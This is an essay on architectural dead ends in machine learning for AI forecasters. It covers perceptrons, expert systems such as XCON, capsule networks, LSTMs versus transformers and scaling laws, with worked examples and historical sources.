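# Architectural dead ends in machine learning and what they teach forecasters

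## What an architecture is and what counts as a dead end

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve by adjusting themselves to examples, rather than following instructions a programmer wrote out in full. An architecture is the fixed design of a learning system: what it stores, how its parts connect and in what order it computes. Architectures that share a core idea and build on one another form a lineage. Since the 1950s researchers have taken up one lineage after another, and most of these no longer lead the tasks that made them famous. Some came back after years of neglect. The current leader is the transformer, which a team at Google introduced in 2017 and most of today's best-known AI systems use. Forecasters of AI progress have to judge how long its lead will last, and much of the available evidence comes from what happened to earlier lineages.

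### Networks, weights and compute

A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. With inputs of 1 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the sum is −0.1, so a neuron that responds only to sums above zero outputs zero. The network stores what it has learned in the weights, and its architecture is the part that stays the same while the weights change.

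Training usually starts from random weights. The training program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. That direction is hard to work out for a weight in the middle of the network, because a change there alters everything after it. Backpropagation computes the direction for each weight. As Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains, it starts at the last layer, finds how each connection there affects the error, and uses those results to do the same for the layer before, and so on back to the input. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the method in 1986, though others had found the basic idea earlier.

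Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. For transformers, it is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, a rule of thumb that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) also use in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. A model with one billion weights and 20 billion tokens of text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Most of this arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that Nvidia developed for video games and that do many small calculations at once.

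A network's architecture is separate from its size. In 1998 Yann LeCun described a document-reading network with seven layers and 60,000 weights. AlexNet, which won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, had eight layers and 60 million weights, and Understanding AI finds few architectural differences between the two. A design can fail at one size and succeed at another, so it is hard to tell whether a failure was due to the architecture or the size.

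### Recurrent networks and attention

A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as text or speech, one step at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory called its state. At each step it combines the next word with the state and overwrites the old state with the result, so what it retains from a long document has to fit into as many numbers as what it retains from a sentence. The steps also have to run in order, because each depends on the result of the last. The most successful version was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which adds learned gates that control how much of the state to keep, replace and pass on. LSTMs led language modelling, the task of predicting the next word of a text, until the transformer overtook them.

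Attention lets each position in a sequence look up and combine information from other positions directly, without that single running memory. In the sentence "the council dropped the plan because it cost too much", the network can compare "it" with every earlier word, give "plan" the most weight and draw on the information held there. During training it can do this for all positions at once, which suits GPUs. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many. A transformer stacks attention layers with feed-forward layers that process each position separately.

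### Four fates

People often call a lineage "dead" when they mean only that it stopped winning. Four outcomes need separate names because they imply different forecasts.

A dead end is a lineage that the field stopped developing for its original task and that has not returned. Capsule networks are close to a pure case. Hinton and two colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2017 as an improvement on convolutional networks, the standard image recognisers of the time, which slide small learned filters across a picture. A capsule replaces the single number that a neuron outputs with a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that an object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position and angle. A routing procedure then assigns parts to wholes. The design did very well on small images of handwritten digits, with fewer weights than its rivals.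 In 2023 Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, reported that the best capsule model reached 60.07% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, against 90.88% for a transformer-based system. They tested 121 versions and found no sign of the hierarchy of parts and wholes that the design was meant to produce. The label is still provisional, and a long essay by Noor (2025), *Are Capsule Networks Still Relevant or Headed for the Trash?*, treated the matter as an open question.

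Expert systems were overtaken but stayed in use. These programs apply if-then rules that people wrote by hand, so they do not learn, but they competed with machine learning for many of the same tasks and the same money. Their market collapsed after the 1980s boom. According to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, the same basic idea then continued as "business logic", and rule-based automation became central to network security. A forecaster could have correctly predicted the end of expert systems as a research programme and still been wrong to expect companies to stop encoding rules.

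A dormant lineage is one that the field gave up and later revived. Neural networks with several layers are the standard example. Few computer scientists worked on them in the 1970s, and interest returned in the mid-1980s.

The perceptron was absorbed, meaning that its basic unit survives as a part of other architectures. Frank Rosenblatt built the original machine in the late 1950s to recognise images. It had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. Nobody would build one for that purpose now, but *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) describes the perceptron as a building block still widely used in neural networks.

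These last two examples are the same history, with the lineage defined narrowly in one and broadly in the other. The lineage was absorbed if it means "machines with one layer of adjustable weights", but if it means "networks of such units", it went dormant and then took over the field. Forecasts about the transformer involve the same choice of definition. A successor that kept attention in a quarter of its layers could count as a replacement or as a new version, and a forecast that leaves this open can hardly turn out wrong.

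### The same lineage at four dates

Whether an architecture counts as a dead end also depends on when one judges it. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) follows a common division of neural network research into three waves: the 1940s to the 1960s, the 1980s to the 1990s, and the period since about 2006. Neural networks might have seemed more like a dead end in 1970 or 2000, between waves, than in 1990 or 2015, during one.

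In 1970 it was sensible to call neural networks a dead end. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published a book the year before on what single-layer perceptrons cannot do. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) recounts that computer scientists had largely dropped neural networks in favour of symbolic AI, which works with explicit symbols and logical rules. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) cites an estimate that a small circle of symbolic researchers at three universities received 75% of the AI funding that the US defence research agency ARPA and the Air Force gave out between 1964 and 1974. By the 1980s AI textbooks had stopped discussing neural networks.

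By 1990 neural networks were an active line of research, and many people thought they were new. In 1994, more than thirty years after Rosenblatt built his perceptron, the head of the AI group at Manchester University called neural nets the "most recent" of the field's few successes, as quoted in Communications of the ACM.

The status of neural networks in 2000 is harder to label. They were reading large numbers of bank checks, but many researchers had left them for the support vector machine, a method that separates two classes of examples by the boundary with the widest margin. *Deep Nets* (2018) dates the decline of the second wave to the rise of this and related methods. The Understanding AI article describes a 2008 AI course at Princeton that left its writer with the impression that neural networks were a "backwater". Citation counts collected by Cardon and colleagues show neural networks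 pulling ahead again from the mid-1990s, but only in comparison with symbolic AI, and the search terms leave out support vector machines. The label "overtaken but still in use" fits neural networks in 2000 best, because they were ahead of symbolic AI but behind their closest rival in machine learning.

Support vector machines won the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011, but AlexNet, a neural network, won in 2012, and by 2015 support vector machines, rather than neural networks, looked overtaken. *Deep Nets* notes that almost all the basic ideas behind many of the successful networks date from the second wave of neural network research. An observer in 2015 could still have been badly wrong about language, where the LSTM led and the transformer was two years away.

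The table gives the labels as of December 2026. The dates are approximate and mark when a lineage led its field or drew the most attention, which can be long after its invention.

| Lineage | Core idea | Prominent | Displaced by | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons | One layer of adjustable weights between input and output | Late 1950s to 1969 | Symbolic AI | Absorbed into later neural networks |
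| Expert systems | If-then rules written by hand | 1980s | Statistical methods that learn from data | Overtaken, still in use as business rules |
| Multi-layer neural networks | Several layers of weights, trained by backpropagation | 1986 to mid-1990s; since 2012 | Support vector machines, for a time | Dominant; dormant in the 1970s, overtaken but still in use around 2000 |
| Support vector machines | The boundary with the widest margin between two classes | Mid-1990s to 2012 | Deep neural networks | Overtaken, still in use on smaller datasets |
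| LSTMs | Step-by-step reading with a gated memory | 2010s | Transformers | Overtaken; related recurrent layers now appear in hybrid models |
| Capsule networks | Vectors that represent parts and wholes | 2017 to about 2020 | Never displaced convolutional networks | Dead end so far |
| Symbolic hybrids | A learned network joined to explicit rules, logic or a program | Several periods since the 1990s | Networks trained without explicit rules | Mixed: many designs dropped, some parts in use |
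| Transformers | Stacked attention and feed-forward layers | Since 2017 | Nothing so far | Dominant, increasingly mixed with recurrent layers |

### What a scaling law is

Comparisons between architectures increasingly rest on scaling laws. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as compute, data or size grows. For compute it often has the form

error = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes (text is never fully predictable), A sets the starting level, and the exponent α sets how fast the rest of the error falls.

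Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs on the same web text and fitted this formula to each family, with E set at 1.9. The fit gave A = 86.2 and α = 0.093 for the transformer, and A = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM. Because of this small difference in α, ten times more compute removes about 19% of the transformer's remaining error and about 14% of the LSTM's.

The effect of that difference grows with compute. At 10^16 FLOP, the formulas put the error above the floor at 2.80 for the transformer and 3.36 for the LSTM, and at 10^20 FLOP they put it at 1.19 and 1.81. The gap can also be expressed as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times less compute the new method needs to match the old one. By these formulas, the transformer matches a 10^16 FLOP LSTM with about 7 times less compute and a 10^20 FLOP LSTM with about 90 times less. The larger figure is an extrapolation,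 since the biggest transformer in the experiments had only about 29 million weights.

If the two curves are extended to smaller compute budgets, they cross at around 10^13 FLOP, below which the LSTM would do better. That point is far outside the range of the fit and should not be taken as a measurement, but it illustrates a possibility that Gundlach and colleagues raise, that a method could do worse in small tests and still be better at scale. A forecaster who compares two architectures at a single small budget can't separate the effects of A and α, and α determines which architecture does better in the long run.

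### A small sample, chosen with hindsight

The table is very little to generalise from. It has eight rows, and one of them, the transformer, has no outcome yet. Several of the others are neural networks that share backpropagation and often the same hardware, so they are not independent trials.

The selection is also biased, because lineages get into histories when they once had a large following or won in the end. Designs that a few people tried and dropped left no name to search for. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in language processing, who described a recurring cycle in which a key paper appears, researchers apply its method to everything in reach, and exploration of alternatives resumes only when the easy gains run out. One interviewee complained that the field collapses onto one approach while "everything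 else gets abandoned". Nobody ran those abandoned designs at scale, so we don't know how many would have failed.

Even with many cases, it is hard to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. One widely used estimate, based on hundreds of past language models, is that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues report an argument by Whitfill that this figure may be around ten times too high, because the models in such samples that used more compute also tended to use better methods.

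Hindsight can also make a worthless warning sign look reliable. Suppose a sign has only a 50% chance of matching whether each lineage lasted. It still has a 1 in 128 chance of matching all seven settled lineages. Someone who already knows the outcomes can easily think of fifty candidate signs. If all fifty are worthless in this way and independent of each other, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about one in three.

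A partial protection against hindsight is to use only evidence that people had before the outcome, and to look hardest at the cases where it misled them. Neural networks in 1970 are the obvious first case. A published proof counted against them and most of the money went to other approaches, but both were poor guides to the next fifty years.

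## Expert systems: knowledge written and maintained by hand

Businesses began using symbolic AI in the 1980s, in the form of expert systems. Designers wanted to capture a specialist's knowledge, such as how to diagnose an infection or configure a computer, as rules a program could apply. A useful first version was quick to build, but people had to make every change to the rules by hand, so a large system was expensive to maintain.

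### How rules produce an answer

A rule-based system has three parts: a working memory that holds the facts of the current case, a rule memory that holds if-then rules, and an inference engine. The engine is a general program that compares the rules with the facts, picks a rule whose conditions all hold and carries out its action. It then repeats the process with the changed facts until no rule applies. Because the engine contains no knowledge of the subject, companies could sell it without rules, as a "shell", for customers to fill with their own.

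The best-known commercial expert system configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who developed it, called it R1, and DEC called it XCON. DEC let customers choose the parts of its VAX machines almost freely. A typical order had about 90 components, and some orders lacked essential parts or combined incompatible ones. Staff called technical editors checked the orders by hand. According to Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, three attempts to automate the job with ordinary programs had failed before McDermott took it on in December 1978.

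The three rules below are simplified versions of constraints that McDermott drew from DEC's experts in *R1* (1980). Disk drives connect to the computer through adaptors, and the main cabinet has room for only three adaptors of any kind.

1. If the order has more than eight drives per drive adaptor, add a drive adaptor.
2. If the order has more than three adaptors in total and no expansion cabinet, add an expansion cabinet.
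3. If a drive is unconnected and some drive adaptor has fewer than eight drives, connect the drive to that adaptor.

The first two rules belong to the subtask of completing the order, and the third to the subtask of connecting the drives. The program moves to the second subtask when no rule in the first applies.

Suppose an order lists ten drives, one drive adaptor and two adaptors for other equipment. At first only rule 1 applies, because one adaptor can't serve ten drives. The rule adds a second drive adaptor. The order now has four adaptors, so rule 2 applies and adds a cabinet. Then neither rule applies, and rule 3 runs once for each of the ten drives. The extra drives led to the added cabinet, even though no rule mentions both drives and cabinets.

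XCON's actual rules were longer, and one for placing a terminal connector had eight conditions. McDermott's conference paper of the same year, also called *R1*, reports that an average order took 1,056 rule applications. When several rules applied at once, the engine chose a rule that matched all the data another rule matched, plus more, on the assumption that someone had written it for a special case.

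### Getting the rules out of people

Much of what DEC's experts knew was not written down. They could reliably describe the order of the steps, but they supplied most of the detail only when they saw a mistake. McDermott therefore ran orders through the program, showed the results to an expert and asked what was wrong. They then found the rule responsible and either corrected it or split it into two rules for situations the old one had treated as the same.

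McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) shows how hard it was to estimate the amount of missing knowledge. The first prototype, in April 1979, had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. McDermott guessed that it held half the knowledge it needed. By September it had about 750 rules, and two-thirds of its knowledge concerned special situations. The experts had wrongly sworn that they had told him everything about two of the subtasks.

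Researchers called this difficulty the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. In *Implications for AI Research*, a history of the expert-systems boom presented at the AAAI conference, Senator (2026) recalls that people in the field saw it as the main obstacle to AI for specialised tasks. It also hurt the companies that sold shells, because most of a customer's cost came from filling the shell with rules.

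XCON's history suggests that the first round of knowledge acquisition took less work than what followed. McDermott spent less than one person-year building the version that DEC tested. Bobrow and colleagues report that turning it into the product as it stood in 1986 took more than 50 person-years.

### XCON's record

In October and November 1979 six experts checked XCON's output for 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than DEC's human configurers worked out. The 50 orders covered only a tiny fraction of what customers could ask for, and XCON did less well in regular use, which began in January 1980. From May to December, staff at the plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong input, confusion by the person reporting, errors in the component database, wrong rules and missing rules. The first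 two were not the program's fault, so about a quarter of orders probably ran into a real fault.

DEC nearly cancelled the project three times because, according to Bobrow and colleagues, managers had expected an instant expert. But by 1986, XCON was configuring over 97% of VAX-11 orders. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports 80,000 orders processed by that year, accuracy of 95 to 98% and savings of about $25 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives the same savings figure, and both probably repeat one estimate from DEC, which also sold computers for building expert systems. Even if the true savings were only one-fifth as large, they would have covered the 50 person-years of development within a year, at $100,000 per person-year.

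### Sixty rules a week

McDermott wrote in 1980 that refining and extending a rule-based system was "quite easy". Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming increasingly difficult to change. It had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year.

| Date | Rules | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
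| April 1979 | About 250 | Prototype for simple orders | McDermott |
| September 1979 | About 750 | After five months of experts' corrections | McDermott |
| June 1980 | About 500 | After a complete rewrite | McDermott |
| December 1980 | About 850 | New functions and missing knowledge added | McDermott |
| 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 models made in the US | Polit |
| 1986 | About 3,500 | Also covers the more complicated PDP-11 family | Bobrow and colleagues |
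| 1987 | 6,200 | DEC is writing a successor | Soloway and colleagues |

The last three dates are dates of publication, so the steep rise at the end may partly reflect delays in printing.

Half of 6,200 rules is 3,100 a year, or about 60 a week and 12 per working day. The number of edits could be higher, since a rule that changed three times may count only once. Sixty changes a week would occupy six people full time if each change took half a day to make and test, or twelve people if each took a full day.

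Each change tends to take longer as rules accumulate, because rules affect one another through the facts they share. Suppose DEC brings out an adaptor that serves 16 drives instead of eight, and somebody updates rule 1 in the example. The ten-drive order now correctly gets one drive adaptor and no expansion cabinet. But rule 3 still contains the old limit, so it connects only eight drives, leaving two unconnected, and the program finishes without an error message. The mistake is easy to spot among three rules, but with 6,200, somebody has to find every rule that depends on the old limit.

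McDermott measured these connections in 1980. On average, three different rules could run immediately before a given rule, and three could run immediately after it. Tracing a change's effects three steps ahead could therefore have meant checking 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 rules. The engine also preferred special cases, so a new rule with more conditions could run in place of an old one that nobody had touched. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, called XCON's maintenance a "nightmare" and blamed it largely on rules whose function nobody had clearly specified.

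Signs of this problem appeared early. Carnegie Mellon had already rewritten XCON in 1980, after additions had made it redundant and convoluted. The rewrite took four person-months and cut the program from 750 rules to 500, even though it added some functions. McDermott wrote in 1981 that XCON would probably need another rewrite, and by 1987 DEC was writing a successor in RIME, a new rule language it had designed for easier maintenance. Polit, writing from inside DEC in *R1 And Beyond* (1984), said maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's staff had needed about a year, and much help from the university, to take over XCON. The company then set up a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship to train more people.

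Bobrow and colleagues still judged XCON's maintenance well worth its high cost. DEC had one task that came up thousands of times a year, and the savings were large enough to cover the salaries of a permanent team. A system that saved $100,000 a year could not have paid for even a small maintenance team.

### What happened to the other systems

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, used a telephone survey to follow up an important subset of the commercial expert systems from the early and mid-1980s that were listed in a catalogue compiled in 1987. Between 1987 and 1992, most fell into disuse or their owners abandoned them, while about a third continued to thrive. If the losses came at a steady rate, about 20% of the remaining systems were lost each year.

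Many of these systems were short-lived, and Gill found that the most significant causes appeared to be managerial. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities shifted. Failure to meet technical or economic goals did not explain these systems' short lives.

People usually blame the technology for the decline of expert systems. In Senator's version of this story, expert systems were unreliable at the edges of their knowledge, lacked common sense, could not learn, handled uncertainty poorly and cost too much to build and maintain. Once people understood these limits, they came to see expert systems as a failed technology.

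The two accounts partly agree. Losing developers and botching the handover are management failures, but they do more damage to a program whose knowledge goes out of date unless trained people keep editing it. Gill's evidence therefore fits the view that hand-written knowledge was a weakness of the design. The other two causes, user resistance and shifting priorities, can end any software project. Senator also points out that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so even a program that diagnosed well saved the doctor little time.

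The accounts conflict over whether the systems did the work their owners had bought them for. Gill's evidence is more direct because it covers individual systems, but a catalogue of commercial applications probably leaves out many projects that never got past a demonstration. People explaining why a project ended may also prefer to blame the organisation. And a survival rate of one-third is hard to interpret without the rate for ordinary business software of the same age.

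Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal (1995), in *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success*, partly support Gill. They analysed data from 69 project managers, collected by an IBM centre for expert systems in manufacturing, and linked success to the quality of the developers, the characteristics of the users and how far users took part in development. The support is only partial because the quality of the shell also mattered, and because the study measured success by user satisfaction rather than by whether a system lasted five years.

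Even the number of working systems is uncertain. Mingers and Adlam (1989) searched the literature and found few reports of systems in actual use. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* later found records of 440 in use, with 97% of the papers dating from 1986 or later. Publication delays may explain some of the gap. Companies also had little reason to publish reports on routine programs or to announce that they had switched one off.

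### Forecasts of the market

Vendors and analysts expected much more. Gill recalls a prediction of a $4 billion market that was about ten times too high. The British consultancy Butler Cox (1987) opened a report to its corporate members with a chapter presenting expert systems as "an opportunity for business now". In the Time article, Du Pont's head of AI said the company had 200 systems in use and expected 2,000 by 1990.

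Cutter Information Corp.'s trade newsletter *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now* (1990) estimated that American vendors of expert-system tools took in about $105 million in 1989, including consulting. The $4 billion prediction covered the whole market, so the difference between the two figures isn't the size of the miss.

The newsletter's sales forecasts for 1989 were too high in all four categories of general-purpose tool. It forecast sales of 7,000 mid-sized tools but later estimated that vendors had sold about 4,500. For mainframe tools the figures were 400 and 237, and for tools written in the programming language Lisp they were 1,100 and 970. Sales of small tools for personal computers also fell short of the forecast 70,000. Yet the newsletter graded eight of its 11 written predictions for that year as right, one as mostly right and two as wrong. Many of these predictions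 were loose enough to be right even if the sales forecasts were far off, such as the prediction that the market would grow slowly.

The newsletter projected that vendors' income would rise by about a third in 1990 and declared that "the AI winter is over". Senator dates that winter, a period of reduced funding and interest, from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. The newsletter's editors knew the industry well and had just watched several vendors fail, but they thought those failures were clearing out weak companies before a recovery.

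Some researchers had been uneasy much earlier. At a 1984 panel, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott of Yale described "deep unease" among AI researchers with more than about four years in the field. Their unease was a better guide than the sales forecasts, but it suggested trouble for AI in general, and a forecaster could not have used it to predict which designs would survive.

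### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

One response to the narrowness of expert systems was to write far more rules. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 and led it until he died in 2023. The plan was to record everyday knowledge in formal logic so that programs in many fields could use it. This included facts that specialists never think to mention, such as that a person can't be in two cities at once. Senator calls Cyc perhaps the most significant research direction to come out of the boom.

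Common sense changes more slowly than a computer catalogue, so Cyc's rules were less likely to need the yearly turnover that XCON's did. Acquiring the knowledge was a much larger problem. DEC's experts could not list everything they knew about two small subtasks, and nobody can say when a list of what adults take for granted is complete. XCON's builders at least had real orders to show them what was missing.

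Language models now acquire much of this knowledge from text. Senator treats them as another way to capture knowledge, and describes what they store as extensive and easy to use but uncurated and sometimes inaccurate. As a route to general common sense, Cyc is better described as overtaken than as a dead end, because its developers never stopped working on it.

### Where rules survived

Rules lasted longest inside other software. Besides the business logic and security tools mentioned earlier, Senator points to rule processing as a feature of Oracle and other database systems. Large companies relied on databases, and a stand-alone expert system wasn't much use unless it connected to them. Many early systems ran on specialised Lisp machines, which lost out to cheaper general-purpose computers, but the rules could run on those computers too.

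Payroll, an example from Bobrow and colleagues, is well suited to explicit rules. A rule-based program could calculate an employee's tax and show how it would change with two more deductions. The developers don't have to uncover an expert's unspoken habits, because lawmakers have already written the rules down. When the law changes, somebody has to update the program whether or not it uses an inference engine. The same holds for many insurance policies, price lists and eligibility tests. Researchers also tried combining rules with neural networks, with mixed results.

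### The comparison with today's boom

Senator mainly aims to draw lessons from the expert-systems boom for the present one in large language models. He counts two papers at the 2023 AAAI conference whose titles mention such models, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. In 1982, near the start of the earlier boom, nine titles mentioned experts or expert systems. The conference was much smaller then, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference. He also compares investment of around $1 billion in 1985 with more than $252 billion of corporate AI investment in 2024. Prices roughly tripled in between, so the later figure is still more than 80 times the earlier one after inflation, though it covers all of AI.

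Senator describes three ways for a boom to end. In disillusionment, which he thinks expert systems went through, inflated hopes collapse and funding dries up. In realism, expectations sink gradually until people use the technology as one component among others. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did. He hopes for realism and does not rule out explosion. This is a weak forecast because the three endings cover nearly everything that could happen and he gives them no probabilities.

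The analogy works best for the way organisations adopt new tools. Any of Gill's four managerial causes could end a project that uses a language model. Senator also cites a finding from MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots are failing. That figure is not comparable with Gill's survival rate of one-third, because pilots are early trials and Gill's sample came from a catalogue of commercial applications.

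The comparison works less well for the architecture. XCON's knowledge grew only as fast as people could write and check rules, and each addition made later changes harder. A language model learns from text that people wrote for other reasons, and its developers can add knowledge by training it on more text. This requires computing power and leaves them with less control. When XCON made a mistake, a trained person could find and read the responsible rule, but nobody can do the same with billions of weights. XCON's greatest burden, maintaining rules by hand, therefore has no close equivalent in a language model, so a forecaster who expects the transformer to fail needs to identify a different cause.

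A fall in investment would not show whether the transformer is a dead end. Funding for expert systems collapsed while companies kept using rules, and investors could also lose money on language models while the transformer remained the best available design.

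## Perceptrons: what a proof of a limit does and does not predict

Minsky and Papert's 1969 book proved theorems about what the perceptron could not compute, whereas nobody proved that expert systems could not work. Many people later blamed those theorems for the long neglect of neural networks. Researchers have since proved limits for the transformer and its recurrent rivals, so it matters how much a forecaster can infer from such a proof.

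### The machine and its learning rule

Each output of a single-layer perceptron is 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. In Rosenblatt's machine, fixed connections ran from the camera's pixels to "association units" that each responded to a small set of pixels. Its one layer of adjustable weights connected these units to the outputs.

The learning rule changes nothing after a right answer. If the perceptron outputs 0 and should have output 1, the rule adds each input to its weight and lowers the threshold by 1. After the opposite mistake, it subtracts each input from its weight and raises the threshold by 1. Suppose the two weights and the threshold all start at 0, and the inputs 1 and 0 should produce the output 1. The weighted sum is 0, which does not exceed the threshold, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 0. The rule raises the first weight to 1 and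 lowers the threshold to −1, and the same inputs now produce 1. Rosenblatt proved that if any setting of the weights classifies every example correctly, the rule finds one after a finite number of corrections.

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the 1958 public demonstration, in which a perceptron simulated on an IBM computer distinguished squares on the left of a field from squares on the right in 97 of 100 trials. The New York Times reported that the Navy, which paid for the work, expected a machine able to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. The simulated perceptron grouped pictures by how much they overlapped, so it could not recognize that a square on the left and one on the right were the same shape.

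### Why one layer cannot compute XOR

The function XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. A perceptron that computes XOR has to satisfy four inequalities:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

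Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Because θ ≥ 0, we also have 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. That contradicts the last inequality, so no weights can satisfy all the inequalities, however long the training lasts.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This hidden unit has a weight of 1 on each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are 1. The output unit has a weight of 1 on each input, a weight of −2 on the hidden unit, and a threshold of 0.5. Its sum is 0 when neither input is on, 1 when one is on, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are on, so it switches on only when exactly one input is on.

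Specialists knew all this well before 1969. Olazaran cites a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins that used XOR to illustrate the limits of a single layer. Hawkins wrote that networks with more layers could compute any such function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the middle layers.

### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

The book *Perceptrons* covered much more than XOR. Minsky and Papert studied machines in which each association unit receives only part of the picture, since a unit that received all of it could solve the whole problem before the adjustable weights were applied. They defined a perceptron's order as the largest number of pixels that any one unit receives, and asked how high the order had to be for a given task.

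*Perceptrons* proved that at least one unit has to see every pixel to compute parity, which is whether the number of dark pixels is odd or even. In Rosenblatt's machine, each association unit could connect to at most 40 of the 400 pixels. The book also proved that the number of pixels a unit must see to judge connectedness, which is whether a figure is all in one piece, grows without limit as the picture gets larger. On a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, that number would be many hundreds.

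Minsky and Papert also proved that a perceptron can't judge connectedness if each unit sees only a small circle of the picture. A figure made of three long horizontal bars, one above another, shows why. At each end, a short vertical piece joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. In the starting figure, both pieces go to the top bar, so the bottom bar is disconnected. Moving either piece down connects all three bars, but moving both disconnects the top bar. Let s be the perceptron's sum for the starting figure, minus the threshold, and let a and b be the changes in the sum when the left and right pieces move. No unit sees both ends, so moving both pieces changes the sum by a + b. To judge all four figures correctly, the perceptron needs s ≤ 0, s + a > 0, s + b > 0 and s + a + b ≤ 0. These are the four XOR inequalities with s in place of −θ, so they can't all hold.

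Minsky and Papert added that an ordinary computer program could do such tasks easily. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people can't do them at a glance either, and asked whether anyone could see if the number of dots in a newspaper photograph was odd or even. He also objected that perceptron researchers had always regarded the single-layer machine as just a first step.

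*Perceptrons* contained no theorem about machines with several adjustable layers. It offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", said it was important to confirm or reject that judgement, and acknowledged that someone might discover a powerful learning theorem for such machines. The book's proofs are correct, but the judgement, on which the future of the field depended, turned out to be wrong.

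### Why researchers left

In the popular account, Rosenblatt oversold the perceptron, *Perceptrons* exposed its limits, and funders turned to symbolic AI. Minsky helped spread this version, saying in a 1981 profile that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons up to 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". Papert was more sceptical. In his essay *One AI or Many?*, on the Daily Papert site, he compared the standard history to a fairy tale in which he had been given a part.

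In 1989 Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that two of the three main American groups had given up neural networks before *Perceptrons* came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford spent years looking for a way to train more than one layer. Widrow recalled that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Around 1965 the group turned to signal processing, where its learning rule for single units worked very well. Engineers later used the rule in modems and to cancel echoes on telephone lines. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran into the same problem, and its funding ended in about 1966. The group then hired a former student of Minsky's to teach it Lisp, and won ARPA money for a robot built on symbolic methods.

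Threshold units were a real obstacle to backpropagation, which needs units that respond smoothly. A threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a slight change to a weight in the middle of the network usually leaves the output unchanged and doesn't show which way to move the weight.

Rosenblatt kept working until he died in a boating accident in 1971, but he was short of money, and accounts of why conflict. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main backer, remembered grants of $40,000 or $50,000, at a time when ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or millions. He said Rosenblatt had already failed to attract larger sums well before *Perceptrons* appeared. But a senior colleague at Cornell said in 1971 that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield Amendment, part of the 1970 defence budget, which required military research to serve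 a military need. By that account, he lost the funding at about the time the book appeared, but for an unrelated reason.

Olazaran argues that people settled the meaning of the theorems socially. The proofs covered single-layer machines and did not logically justify rejecting all neural networks. Researchers rejected them because symbolic AI already had the funding, the computers and the leading laboratories. Its supporters also gained from having no rival. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of symbolic AI's founders, counted the absence of a competing theory as evidence for their own. In a later article in *Social Studies of Science*, Olazaran adds that the revival of neural networks in the late 1980s led people to rewrite the official history.

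He also makes the stronger claim that technical superiority can't explain how a scientific controversy ends, because the ending decides what counts as superior. His own interviews fit this poorly. Two groups failed separately at the same technical problem before the book existed, and the field revived after researchers learned to solve it. The interviews may be biased, since by 1989 neural networks were fashionable again and people who had stopped working on them had reason to stress the missing training method. But Hawkins had described the same gap in print in 1961, and Rosenblatt listed it among 15 open problems in 1962.

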